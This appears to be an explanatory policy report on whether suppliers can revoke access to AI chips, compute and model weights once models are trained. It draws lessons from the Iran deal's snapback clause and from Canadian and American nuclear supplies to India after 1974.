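# Can access to AI capabilities be revoked once models are trained?

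## What revoking access to AI means

Under conditional access to artificial intelligence (AI), a supplier provides chips, computing power or AI models on agreed terms and has the right to withdraw them if the recipient breaks those terms. For example, a country might rent several thousand AI chips in a foreign data centre under a contract that lets it train a language model for its health service but forbids military work. The country could then train the model, copy the finished files to computers at home, and use the model for its army. If the data centre's owner finds out and closes the account, the country can no longer use the chips, but it can still run the model on its own computers.

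Closing the account is revocation because the supplier withdraws access it had granted, whether or not the recipient loses the capability that came with it. Residual capability is whatever the recipient can still do afterwards, which in this case is a lot. It would have been close to nothing if the country had only sent questions over a network to a model on someone else's machines. Any answer to whether a supplier can revoke access to AI therefore has to start with what the recipient built or received while it had access, and where that is now held.

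### Training, weights and running a model

A current AI model consists of weights, which are a very long list of numbers, and a fairly short program that combines those numbers with an input to produce an output. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the length of the list at hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers. Engineers use a training process to find these numbers instead of writing them by hand. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical ingredients of training: data, algorithms (the procedures for learning) and compute (computing power). Skilled people have to combine them.

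The main part of training a language model is repeated next-word prediction. The computer uses the current weights to predict the next word in a passage of text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) mentions training sets of more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which it equates with about 128 million books. Developers then usually refine the model with much cheaper training, for instance on human ratings of its answers. The result is a set of files. The chips that produced them can then be used for other work, and the files will run on any large enough set of suitable chips, whoever owns them.

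Running the model takes less computing than training it, because the weights no longer change and the computer processes only one request and its answer rather than trillions of words. Developing a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, while Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single running copy needs "perhaps only a few dozen".

One copy of a model does not serve many people, though. Popular services run so many copies at once that most of the world's AI compute goes to running models. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud division of 90 per cent for its own workload. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers have also made significant gains with techniques that let a model spend more computing power on intermediate steps before answering. A recipient that keeps such a model but is short of chips can get less out of it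 than its developers would. Losing the rented chips would matter a great deal to the country in the example if it wanted to serve millions of patients, but rather little if its users were a few dozen army analysts.

### Flows and stocks

A supplier provides some things as a flow: new chips, software updates, repairs, and hosted access, which means use of a model or chip over a network while the supplier keeps possession of it. The supplier can stop a flow without anyone's consent. Sastry and colleagues point out that whoever holds a chip can shut other people out of it, most crudely by disconnecting its network cable or power. The recipient loses hosted access immediately, but stopping the other flows takes effect gradually, since machines that no longer get spare parts keep working until something breaks.

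Weights, purchased chips and know-how are stocks, meaning that the recipient already has them. To take them back, the supplier needs the recipient's cooperation, force, or a device it built in beforehand. Chips are the easiest to recover because they are physical objects that inspectors can count, they wear out or become obsolete, and one chip cannot be in two places. Weights are files, so deleting one copy does not show whether others remain. Sastry and colleagues make the same point about research papers, which keep circulating after the host takes down the original, and note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Much know-how is tacit, meaning that people learned it by practice and from colleagues and never fully wrote it down. A government that tried to confiscate it would come into conflict with the freedoms of movement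 and thought long before it succeeded.

Recipients can turn flows into stocks. In the opening example, the recipient turned rented chip time into model weights. Recipients can also train a rival model on a hosted model's answers, which is known as distillation. Technicians who work beside a supplier's engineers learn to work without them. A supplier that expects to withdraw access one day therefore has reason to monitor what leaves the data centre, and what kind of work is done there, well before any breach. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify their customers' workloads to verify that nobody is using shared compute to train high-risk models.

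Turning a purchase into something like a rental is harder than the reverse, but conceivable. Engineers have proposed chips that can prove their identity and software to a distant verifier (remote attestation). Buying a chip that stopped working without regular permission would be more like renting it.

Legal agreements can include a snapback clause, a term that comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under such a clause, earlier restrictions return automatically after one side declares a breach, unless there is a decision to stop them. This shortens the time between breach and withdrawal of access, but it doesn't remove files that the recipient has already copied.

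### Behind the leaders, or below a line

Suppliers withdraw access for two different purposes, and the same leftover model can be acceptable under one and a failure under the other.

The supplier often wants to keep the recipient behind the leaders. Sastry and colleagues, for example, describe export controls on chips as attempts to slow the technological advance of geopolitical rivals. A supplier with this goal can tolerate the recipient keeping a model, because the model becomes outdated. The compute behind notable models doubled roughly every six months between 2010 and early 2023, so a country left with an old model and old chips would have fallen further behind each year. Even a modest delay may matter a lot. Scher and colleagues, writing in late 2025, guessed that if the United States stopped developing AI on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.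 If they are right, a withdrawal that delays the recipient by six months would set it back by as much as the whole gap between the two leading countries.

The supplier may instead want to keep the recipient below a fixed level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Progress elsewhere then doesn't matter, because a model that can give this help on the day of revocation can still give it ten years later.

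The recipient's position may even improve. Refining an existing model takes much less compute than the original training, so the recipient can adapt what it kept to new purposes. As Scher and colleagues note, better algorithms and data also quickly increase what developers can get from a given amount of training compute. A set of chips too small to train a dangerous model today may be enough some years from now, if the chips still work. Under this second aim, withdrawal has to happen before the dangerous model exists or extend to the model's weights.

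### Who proposes conditional access, and why

Much of the case for conditional access comes from people who want to spread the gains from AI. Dennis and colleagues survey these calls for "benefit sharing" in a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and find that advocates have quite different motives. The United Nations' AI Advisory Body wants development and self-determination for poorer countries. Officials of the Trump administration have promoted American AI abroad to counter the influence of adversaries in emerging markets. Another motive is bargaining. States that lead in AI could offer access in return for the adoption of safety standards, which gives countries with small AI industries a reason to accept rules they would otherwise ignore. The bargaining motive most directly calls for conditions on access, and for some consequence when a recipient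 breaks them.

A GovAI paper by Dennis and colleagues sorts the options into three groups: sharing resources, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing financial proceeds. These groups are of limited help in deciding what can be revoked, because each includes both things a supplier can withdraw and things it cannot. Among resources, cloud computing can be "granted, adjusted, or withdrawn" as needed, which Dennis and colleagues value because it allows support to fit each project. Donated chips and trained engineers don't offer this flexibility. Access includes both hosted models, which the owner can switch off, and models with downloadable weights, which the owner cannot. With financial proceeds, a government can cancel next year's payment but has little hope of recovering last year's. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that once capabilities have spread widely, some modes of access make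 it practically impossible to restrict their use or recall them.

However, their main worry about withdrawal is that it could harm the recipient. A leading state could go back on its promises and leave a country that had planned around them more exposed than before. Or it could wait until the country's economy and public services relied on its AI systems, then threaten to cut off access unless the country adopted certain policies. In a shorter summary under the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis note that states with geopolitical aims may see this dependence as an advantage. The full report calls for mechanisms to hold suppliers to their commitments. It contains no matching procedure for recipients, and does not say who would declare a country in breach or what that country would have to hand back.

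These two concerns conflict. A government that fears arbitrary withdrawal will want its own chips and its own copy of the weights, which the supplier cannot easily recover if the government breaches the agreement. Offering only hosted access lets the supplier cut off a recipient after a breach, but it leaves the recipient more exposed to arbitrary withdrawal. A contract clause seems unlikely to remove this conflict, although a neutral body that decides when a breach has occurred might reduce it.

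*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) gives withdrawal a more central role. The proposal is modelled on Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953, in which the United States undertook to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting the danger from weapons. Member states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and stopping non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. A state that failed to comply would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software. This sanction relies on the position of the United States and its democratic allies in the chip supply chain, where they contribute more than 90 per cent of the value.

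Expelling a state stops future sharing but does not recover what the state already holds. O'Keefe warns that a recipient might defect and "walk away with shared assets (e.g., compute and model weights)". Benefit sharing would have to empower recipients and also survive their defection, and the tools to achieve both do not yet exist. Of the benefits O'Keefe lists, subsidised use of deployed models and reserved capacity for running them come closest to doing both, because they could stay on the supplier's machines, whereas the recipient keeps cash and domestic expertise for good. The nuclear analogy is also weaker here, because a model does not use up its weights, while a reactor needs more fuel, which gives the fuel supplier lasting leverage.

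The strictest of these schemes is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is a clear case of the fixed-level aim because it aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Parties would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, gather their larger chip clusters in declared sites, and accept continuous monitoring there by a new international agency.

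Countries that join the treaty get easier access to AI chips. Under Article VI, sales of AI chips between parties carry a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. Chipmaking equipment gets no presumption of approval even between parties, and the agency would first weigh the risk that the buyer might divert it or leave the treaty. If Anyone Builds It explains this stricter rule in notes to the article. AI chips typically last only a few years, but a country that joined, built up a chip industry and then withdrew could keep producing chips for many more.

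After a violation, the treaty's executive council could order extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which extend to cyber sabotage. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, concentrating chips in declared sites would also make them easier to destroy if a party keeps violating the treaty. The treaty's list of measures does not mention model weights. An accused state also has five days to provide clarification before the dispute goes to the council, which is ample time to copy a model to machines the agency does not monitor.

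Those machines could be few. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside the monitored sites, and a cluster of that size performs about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. Scher and colleagues list the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations of training, which would take such a cluster 2.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or about eight years of running nonstop at full speed. Sastry and colleagues suggest a few dozen chips for running one copy of a large model, which is only somewhat more than the limit, and smaller models need fewer. A state that lost all its declared chips would therefore have little chance of training a successor on the rest, but it could probably keep using a model it had already hidden.

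## The Iran nuclear deal and its snapback clause

The best-known snapback clause is in the Iran nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran reached in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The deal limited Iran's nuclear work, and in return the UN Security Council ended the sanctions it had imposed between 2006 and 2010. Iran thus gained conditional access to trade and finance, where an AI agreement would cover access to chips or models. Iran already had its centrifuges when it made the deal, so the other countries could reimpose the sanctions but could not take back the centrifuges.

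Most of the limits concerned enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise that share a little at a time, and engineers connect them in cascades so that each machine feeds the next. Power reactors usually run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons need about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce both, so the deal capped how many Iran could run, how far it could enrich and how much enriched uranium it could keep. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checked compliance.

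### How the clause works

The clause is in Security Council Resolution 2231, which the UN published in full with its account of the meeting, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). Under paragraph 11, any state participating in the deal may notify the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the commitments. The notifying state doesn't need the IAEA, a court or the rest of the Council to agree.

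Under the deal, a complaint goes to a joint commission of the parties before it reaches the Security Council. The commission has up to 35 days to resolve the complaint and can refer it to foreign ministers, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). The complaining state turns to the Council only after this stage, and a second period of 30 days then begins. The whole process takes about 65 days if nobody extends it.

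During those 30 days, the Council must vote on a draft resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief. If no member submits one within ten days, the Council's president must do so. If the Council has not adopted it by the end of the 30 days, six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time, just as they did before the deal.

The wording of that vote matters because a Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members. If the Council had to vote on bringing sanctions back, Russia or China could veto them. Because the vote is on keeping the relief instead, Britain or France could veto the relief and restore the sanctions alone, even against the other fourteen members.

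The notifying state can stop the 30-day countdown by telling the Council that Iran has resolved the issue. The Council can also stop it, but only by passing another resolution, which is open to veto. In practice the 30 days are a period for bargaining in which the notifying state has most of the leverage.

Paragraphs 14 and 15 cover business already done. Restored sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts signed before the restoration, provided that the work is consistent with the deal, Resolution 2231 and the earlier resolutions. A contract for something the earlier resolutions prohibited is therefore not protected. The clause does not require Iran to return goods or money it received while the relief lasted. The drafters also exempted some work that made the programme less dangerous, such as exporting surplus enriched uranium and rebuilding the Arak reactor to a safer design, so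 that other countries could lawfully keep helping with it after a snapback.

Paragraph 13 records Iran's statement that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments. Triggering the clause could therefore lead Iran to abandon whatever limits it was still observing.

### Its use in 2020 and 2025

The United States left the deal in May 2018, reimposed its own sanctions, and in August 2020 tried to trigger snapback anyway. It argued in a legal memorandum, circulated by the United Nations (2020), that the resolution gives it a fixed right to do so, whatever happened to the deal. Paragraph 10 does list the United States by name among the participants. Most other Council members replied that a country that had left the deal was no longer a participant, and they treated the notification as void. The drafters had made the later steps automatic, but this first attempt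 failed because members disputed whether the United States was entitled to make it.

Britain, France and Germany (the E3), which had stayed in the deal, sent their notification on 28 August 2025. They had little time left, because Resolution 2231 and its snapback clause would expire on 18 October. According to Security Council Report, they also wanted to finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October. In the notification, published as *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (2025), the E3 accused Iran of exceeding its limits on enriched uranium, heavy water and centrifuges, and of ending the inspections that the deal required.

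On 19 September the Council voted on the draft to continue the relief. Four members supported it (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine opposed it and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so the E3 did not need a veto. A week later China and Russia proposed a six-month extension of the deal, and that proposal failed by the same vote. The old resolutions took effect again on schedule, at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September. They restored an arms embargo, asset freezes, travel bans, limits on trade in nuclear and missile goods, and a ban on uranium enrichment (Nichols, 2025, *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*).

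Russia's representative told the Council that "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). China, Iran and Russia's *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (2025) argues that the E3 lacked legal standing because they had stopped performing their own commitments, and that they had not exhausted the dispute procedure. The text favours the E3 on standing, since paragraph 11 requires only that the notifying state be a participant, and the E3, unlike the United States, had never left the deal. On the dispute procedure, the E3 could cite their referral of the matter to the joint commission in January 2020 and the years of meetings that followed.

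The dispute has still had practical effects. The restored resolutions authorised a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, and the UN's secretary-general proposed members, but the Council never approved them. In September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate. Eleven members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal, according to the Associated Press article *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). The snapback clause protected the return of the sanctions from a veto, but not the ordinary Council decisions needed to enforce them. The article mentions one possible substitute, a monitoring team that includes the E3 and the United States, modelled on the one set up after a Russian veto ended the UN's panel on North Korea in 2024.

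### What Iran could give up, and what it had learned

Iran made large physical concessions in 2015 and 2016. Samantha Power, then the American ambassador to the UN, told the Council that the deal would cut Iran's centrifuges by two thirds and its enriched uranium by 98 per cent. Iran shipped most of the uranium to Russia and stored the surplus centrifuges at its Natanz site, where the IAEA could watch them. It also removed the core vessel from the Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium for weapons, and filled the vessel with concrete.

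Iran could reverse some of these steps more easily than others. It could reinstall a stored centrifuge fairly quickly, but it had to enrich new uranium to replace what it had shipped abroad, and the reactor vessel filled with concrete was useless. Inspectors could verify all three steps, though, and a later agreement could require Iran to repeat the first two.

Governments summarise the effect of such steps as breakout time, or how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building the bomb takes longer. The Obama administration made the estimates in the first two rows below, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency made the one for May 2025.

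| Date | Iran's enriched uranium | Breakout time | Source for the uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, before the deal | Enough for 10 weapons if enriched further | 2 to 3 months | United Nations |
| 2016 to 2018, under the deal | At most 300 kg of uranium gas, at up to 3.67% | About 12 months | E3 |
| May 2025 | 8,413 kg, of which 409 kg at up to 60% | Probably less than a week | E3 |
| September 2026 | Unverified; last known figure 441 kg at up to 60% | No verified basis | Associated Press |

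Much of the fall in breakout time from a year to a week comes from the uranium Iran has already enriched. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Separating a mass F of feed into a mass P of product and a mass W of waste takes P·V(x<sub>P</sub>) + W·V(x<sub>W</sub>) − F·V(x<sub>F</sub>) units, where x is the share of uranium-235 in each and V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)). To make one kilogram at 90 per cent, a plant needs about 193 units starting from natural uranium, about 52 from the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent, and slightly more than 2 from 60 per cent. (These figures assume waste at 0.3, 0.7 and 20 per cent respectively.) A country with enough material at 60 per cent has therefore done almost all the work. If Iran shipped that material out, its breakout time would rise sharply again, whatever its engineers knew.

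It would probably not rise back to twelve months, however. The deal had allowed limited research on advanced centrifuges, but by November 2019 Iran had exceeded those limits and was testing several cascades of newer machines with uranium. By the time Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites in June 2025, the IAEA had verified 125 full-sized cascades with more than 20,000 centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. These included the old IR-1 and three newer types, the IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6. At Fordow, a plant built under a mountain, two cascades of IR-6 machines were producing uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent.

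The failed talks on restoring the deal give a rough measure of how much this experience mattered. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2022 that American officials expected a restored deal to leave a breakout time well below a year. Similar limits would have produced a shorter breakout time than in 2016 because Iran could now build and run better centrifuges. A new agreement could have recovered part of the lost time by requiring Iran to destroy its advanced centrifuges instead of storing them, but Iran would have kept the experience of making them.

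In remarks on the Crisis Group website, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, also expected the work of "going back to baseline" to be huge, because Iran had meanwhile developed "the most sophisticated centrifuges". The inspectors' records were also incomplete. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving them access to data from their cameras and other monitoring equipment under the deal, and in June 2022 it had the cameras removed. According to the E3 notification, the IAEA had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was producing even before the bombing. Iran may therefore have kept machines or parts that nobody else has counted, as well as the knowledge of how to make more.

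Grossi was blunter after the strikes of June 2025. "You cannot undo the knowledge that you have," he said, as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Iran can't 'disinvent' nuclear tech, may soon resume enrichment*. He told an American interviewer that Iran could have a few cascades enriching again within months (Michigan Public, 2025). These are judgements by an official who wants his inspectors back in the country, and they do not measure how much skill Iran has lost. Israel's strikes killed nuclear scientists, and research on weapons design suggests that unwritten skill can fade when the people who have it are gone. But Iran had run thousands of centrifuges for years, so it is unlikely that only a handful of people had the knowledge.

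A second, longer war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged nuclear sites again. In March Grossi said the fighting had set the programme back considerably but "a lot has survived" (CBS News, *U.N. nuclear watchdog chief says "a lot has survived"*). He doubted estimates of the setback in days or months. The Jerusalem Post reported that he also argued Iran would need no new research to rebuild, because it already knows how to build the facilities.

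By November 2026 the IAEA still had no access to the sites bombed in 2025 and could not locate one of Iran's enrichment plants. Iran had declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there on the 13th, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency's admission that it does not know where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The missing uranium now poses some of the same problems as a hidden copy of a model's weights, although uranium, unlike weights, can be in only one place at a time.

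### Snapback as a deterrent

Defenders of snapback can fairly object that it was meant to influence Iran's behavior, not to erase its knowledge. On their view, the prospect of losing sanctions relief should keep Iran within the limits, and if Iran breaks them anyway, the sanctions return without the Security Council having to agree on them again and pressure Iran to resume negotiations.

Iran's early conduct fits this defence. According to the E3 notification, the IAEA began reporting non-performance in July 2019, three and a half years after the deal took effect and more than a year after the American withdrawal. Fear of snapback may have contributed to Iran's earlier compliance, but so may the wish to keep receiving sanctions relief, and the record is not enough to separate their effects.

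From 2019 onwards, the threat of snapback did not restrain Iran. In the September 2025 debate, China's representative blamed Washington, arguing that American sanctions had already deprived Iran of the economic benefits it was promised. The E3 deny that this excused Iran, but a threat to withdraw a benefit does lose force once someone else has withdrawn most of it. The clause let each participant restore UN sanctions, but it gave the others no way to replace the relief that the United States had cancelled on its own.

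The penalty was also hard to use on a small breach. In November 2019 Iran held 372 kilograms of enriched uranium, not far above its limit. Snapback would have been a drastic response, because it would have restored six resolutions at once and given Iran its stated grounds to abandon the remaining limits. The E3 opened the dispute procedure in January 2020 but soon suspended it and returned to negotiation. By September 2025 the stockpile had reached 48 times the limit, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *E3 joint statement on Iran* (2025). A milder penalty for the first kilograms over the limit might have been more credible, though this can't be tested.

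In the clause's last weeks, the threat of snapback won the E3 a partial concession from Iran, which they lost by carrying out the threat. In July 2025 the E3 had offered to postpone snapback if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to inspectors and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. On 9 September, twelve days after the notification, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming cooperation. France judged it insufficient because Iran still had not disclosed where the uranium was. Once the sanctions returned, Iran moved to suspend the agreement, as the Arms Control Association reported in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

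It is harder to say whether the restored sanctions put much new pressure on Iran. They legally bind every UN member and authorize states to seize prohibited cargo, but the United States already had sweeping sanctions of its own, and two of Iran's most important partners deny that the UN sanctions are in force. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the E3 and the United States were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling" the inspectors. This is weak evidence that the sanctions failed, because two bombing campaigns would have made Iran reluctant to admit inspectors even without snapback.

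The deterrence defence, however, makes it more important when snapback is triggered. If restored sanctions can press a country to stop but cannot undo what it has learned, each year of delay lets it gain more knowledge that it will keep. The resolution gave the Council 30 days to respond to a notification but set no deadline for sending one. The E3 sent theirs more than six years after the first breaches, when Iran had already learned to run advanced centrifuges.

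## Nuclear supplies to India after the 1974 test

Canada and the United States had supplied India with reactors on condition that it used them for peaceful purposes, whereas the countries that bargained with Iran had not supplied its centrifuges and could press it only through trade and finance. When India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, both suppliers could still withhold nuclear goods, but this gave them leverage only where India still needed those goods. CIRUS, a research reactor from Canada, had produced the plutonium for the explosion and ran for another 36 years. The American-built power station at Tarapur needed imported fuel, so the United States could put pressure on India by holding back deliveries until France took over as supplier.

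### CIRUS and the Canadian withdrawal

Canada exported the CIRUS reactor to India in 1956, in the early years of Atoms for Peace. It cost about $17 million, of which Canada paid $9.5 million as foreign aid, according to a history by the anti-nuclear campaigner David Martin, reprinted in DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster* (2016). Its design was copied from a reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, that Canada had built to make plutonium for American weapons.

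A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238, the main component of natural uranium, absorbs neutrons. CIRUS used heavy water to slow the neutrons, which let it run on natural uranium instead of enriched fuel. The United States supplied the heavy water, and Canada supplied half of the first load of fuel, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2006). A reactor loses a little heavy water through leaks but doesn't consume it like fuel, and India could make later fuel from its own uranium. Between 1961 and 1964, India built a reprocessing plant at the same site, Trombay, to separate plutonium from the spent fuel. After that, it needed little or nothing from abroad to keep making plutonium.

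India had promised both suppliers that it would use the CIRUS reactor peacefully, but Canada did not require outside inspections, and the parties disagreed about what "peaceful" meant. In 1970 the United States told India that it would not accept explosives made with the reactor's plutonium as a peaceful use, whatever their purpose. The American diplomat Schneider (1974) acknowledged in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable sent on the day of the test, that India had never agreed to this reading. Schneider also checked what Indian officials had said about their plans and found "no dissimulation."

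The prospect of losing foreign help did not stop India from testing a nuclear device in 1974. In a declassified assessment from February 1972, included in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), State Department analysts predicted that India would call any explosion peaceful. They wrote that one reason India might hold back was its "full awareness" that a test would put foreign assistance at risk. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also warned India directly before the test. India described the test as a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

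On 22 May 1974, four days after the test, Canada suspended shipments of nuclear equipment and material and told its state reactor company to stop cooperating with India. It then spent two years trying to persuade India to accept stricter safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting to detect any diversion to weapons. India would accept them only for two Canadian-designed power reactors in Rajasthan, and on 18 May 1976 Canada formally ended nuclear cooperation.

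The second Rajasthan reactor was still under construction when the Canadian staff stopped work. India finished it, but did not start it up until 1981. Indian firms and laboratories had provided 55 per cent of the content of the first Rajasthan reactor and 75 per cent of the second, and Canada had handed over the design information free of charge. By 1996 India was running six more reactors on the same pattern. The Soviet Union had also replaced some of what Canada no longer supplied, according to Hungarian foreign ministry documents described by the National Security Archive.

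These reactors took a long time to build and often performed badly. Two near Madras, ordered in 1967 and 1971, took 17 and 15 years to enter service. India also kept using a pressure-tube alloy prone to embrittlement until Kakrapar-2, which entered service in 1995 with the alloy used in later Canadian designs. Losing access to Canadian engineers probably explains part of this, though Martin also quotes a former head of India's nuclear regulator who blamed poor organisation at home.

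Canada's withdrawal thus seems to have held back India's civilian programme, but it did not stop CIRUS from making plutonium. The reactor ran until 2010, according to the National Security Archive. In 1985 India started Dhruva, a larger reactor that its own engineers had designed along the same lines. Martin estimates that Dhruva could in theory make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, and that a basic weapon needs 5 to 8 kilograms. CIRUS had 40 per cent of Dhruva's power, so at the same rate it could have made about 10 kilograms a year, enough for one or two weapons.

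The United States was in no better position with its heavy water. In June 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too (UMD Digital Archive, *Memorandum of Conversation*, 1974). *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"* (Sarkar, 2019) notes that by the summer of 1976 the Ford administration could no longer deny that India might have used American material in the test. To revoke this supply, the United States would have had to persuade India to drain the reactor and send the heavy water back.

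### Tarapur and the 1978 law

The American company General Electric built Tarapur's two 160-megawatt reactors, which began operating in 1969. They run on low-enriched uranium, which India could not then produce in the quantities they needed. India chose them over a French offer because of a favourable American loan, according to the Wilson Center's *From the peaceful atom to the peaceful explosion*.

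In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply all of Tarapur's enriched uranium for 30 years. In return, according to American officials in *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), a record of U.S. Senate hearings, India agreed to use only American fuel at Tarapur, keep it under safeguards, and get American consent before reprocessing it or transferring it to another country. The United States could also buy any plutonium that India did not need for civil purposes.

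Because Tarapur needed regular fuel deliveries, the United States could repeatedly ask India for further commitments, much as the licensor of a chip could if the licence needed regular renewal. After the 1974 test, the United States obtained an explicit commitment that India would use the American fuel only at Tarapur, and therefore not in any explosive. But this commitment did not cover the other sites where India was making its weapons material.

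The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed on 10 March 1978, was an attempt to extend that leverage to India's whole programme. It made "full-scope safeguards" a condition of American nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons. A buyer had to place all its peaceful nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, including those it had built itself. India refused unless every other country, including those with nuclear weapons, did the same.

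Deliveries to Tarapur had already begun to fall behind schedule. In March 1978 India's prime minister told parliament that the debate over the bill had delayed one consignment (Parliament of India, 1978). Three American environmental groups had also become involved in the licensing case. President Carter eventually authorised the 7,638-kilogram shipment by executive order (American Presidency Project, *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*).

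The next two licence applications, from September 1978 and August 1979, led to a dispute over the law's grace period. The law required full-scope safeguards for any application filed after 10 September 1979, and for an earlier one if its first export "would occur" after 10 March 1980. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which issued export licences, took the March date as a deadline for the shipment itself. Neither shipment had left by then, so the NRC unanimously refused both licences in May 1980. The State Department argued that both applications had specified earlier dates and that only government delays had pushed the shipments past March. It read the March date as a way to catch companies that filed early to get around the law.

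The president could overrule the NRC, and Carter did so in June. *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (Carter, 1980) authorised 39,718 kilograms of fuel on the grounds that refusing it would set back non-proliferation. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block the shipments. But blocking them required both chambers, and the Senate voted 48 to 46 to let them through, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

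To secure this narrow win, the administration had promised the Senate that it would send the first shipment immediately and the second only when India needed it. The second shipment never arrived, although India's foreign minister had replied that India already needed it, as *Memorandum From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter* (Muskie, 1980) reported.

### A cut-off that could release the recipient

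India lost a good deal of electricity. According to the State Department, Tarapur was running at reduced capacity by September 1978 to save fuel, and by August 1979 it had almost no fresh fuel left. The Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982), a record of questions in India's upper house, includes a member's statement in October 1982 that the station was running at 40 to 50 per cent of capacity. That would be roughly 130 to 160 megawatts out of 320, in a region where demand exceeded even the station's full output. The member also cited a statement by Prime Minister Indira Gandhi that the fuel would last until 1984. By running the reactors well below full power, India could keep the station open while it looked for another supplier.

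The United States risked losing its rights over the fuel it had already delivered, more than 200 tons by 1980, if it stopped supplying India. India had not reprocessed any of this fuel, but it said the 1963 restrictions would bind it only as long as deliveries continued. Officials feared that after a cut-off India would extract the plutonium and end the inspections at Tarapur, which would have made it the first country to withdraw a facility from IAEA safeguards.

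Henry Rowen, a professor at Stanford University, told the U.S. Senate hearings that the spent fuel contained over 1,000 kilograms of plutonium and was "a kind of hostage". By Martin's figures, that was enough for at least 125 weapons, although plutonium from power reactors is harder to use in them. Rowen called India's position blackmail. On India's reading, the restrictions would lapse in 1993 anyway, so the United States would get 13 more years of restraint in return for the new shipments and would then have nothing left to withhold. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, accepted that the shipments might preserve India's obligations for only "another year or two", but thought the United States could use this time to negotiate.

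Later events suggest that Christopher overestimated the danger of an immediate break. When the second shipment failed to arrive, India did not declare itself free of the agreement. Its foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told parliament in 1982 that the agreement benefited India, which wanted to keep it until 1993 if possible. India warned that it might eventually have to abrogate the agreement. But it preferred receiving fuel to being free to use the spent fuel as it wished, at least while a settlement still seemed possible.

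The same record also gives reason to doubt the administration's fear that another country would supply India instead. State Department officials said in 1980 that the Soviet Union had already offered to fuel Tarapur if the United States did not. But when asked in October 1982 whether the Soviet Union was going to supply the fuel, Rao said no. Another member, Piloo Mody, doubted that any country would supply it on the 1963 terms. Even so, the threat of a rival supplier had helped persuade Carter's officials to keep shipping fuel.

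### France takes over

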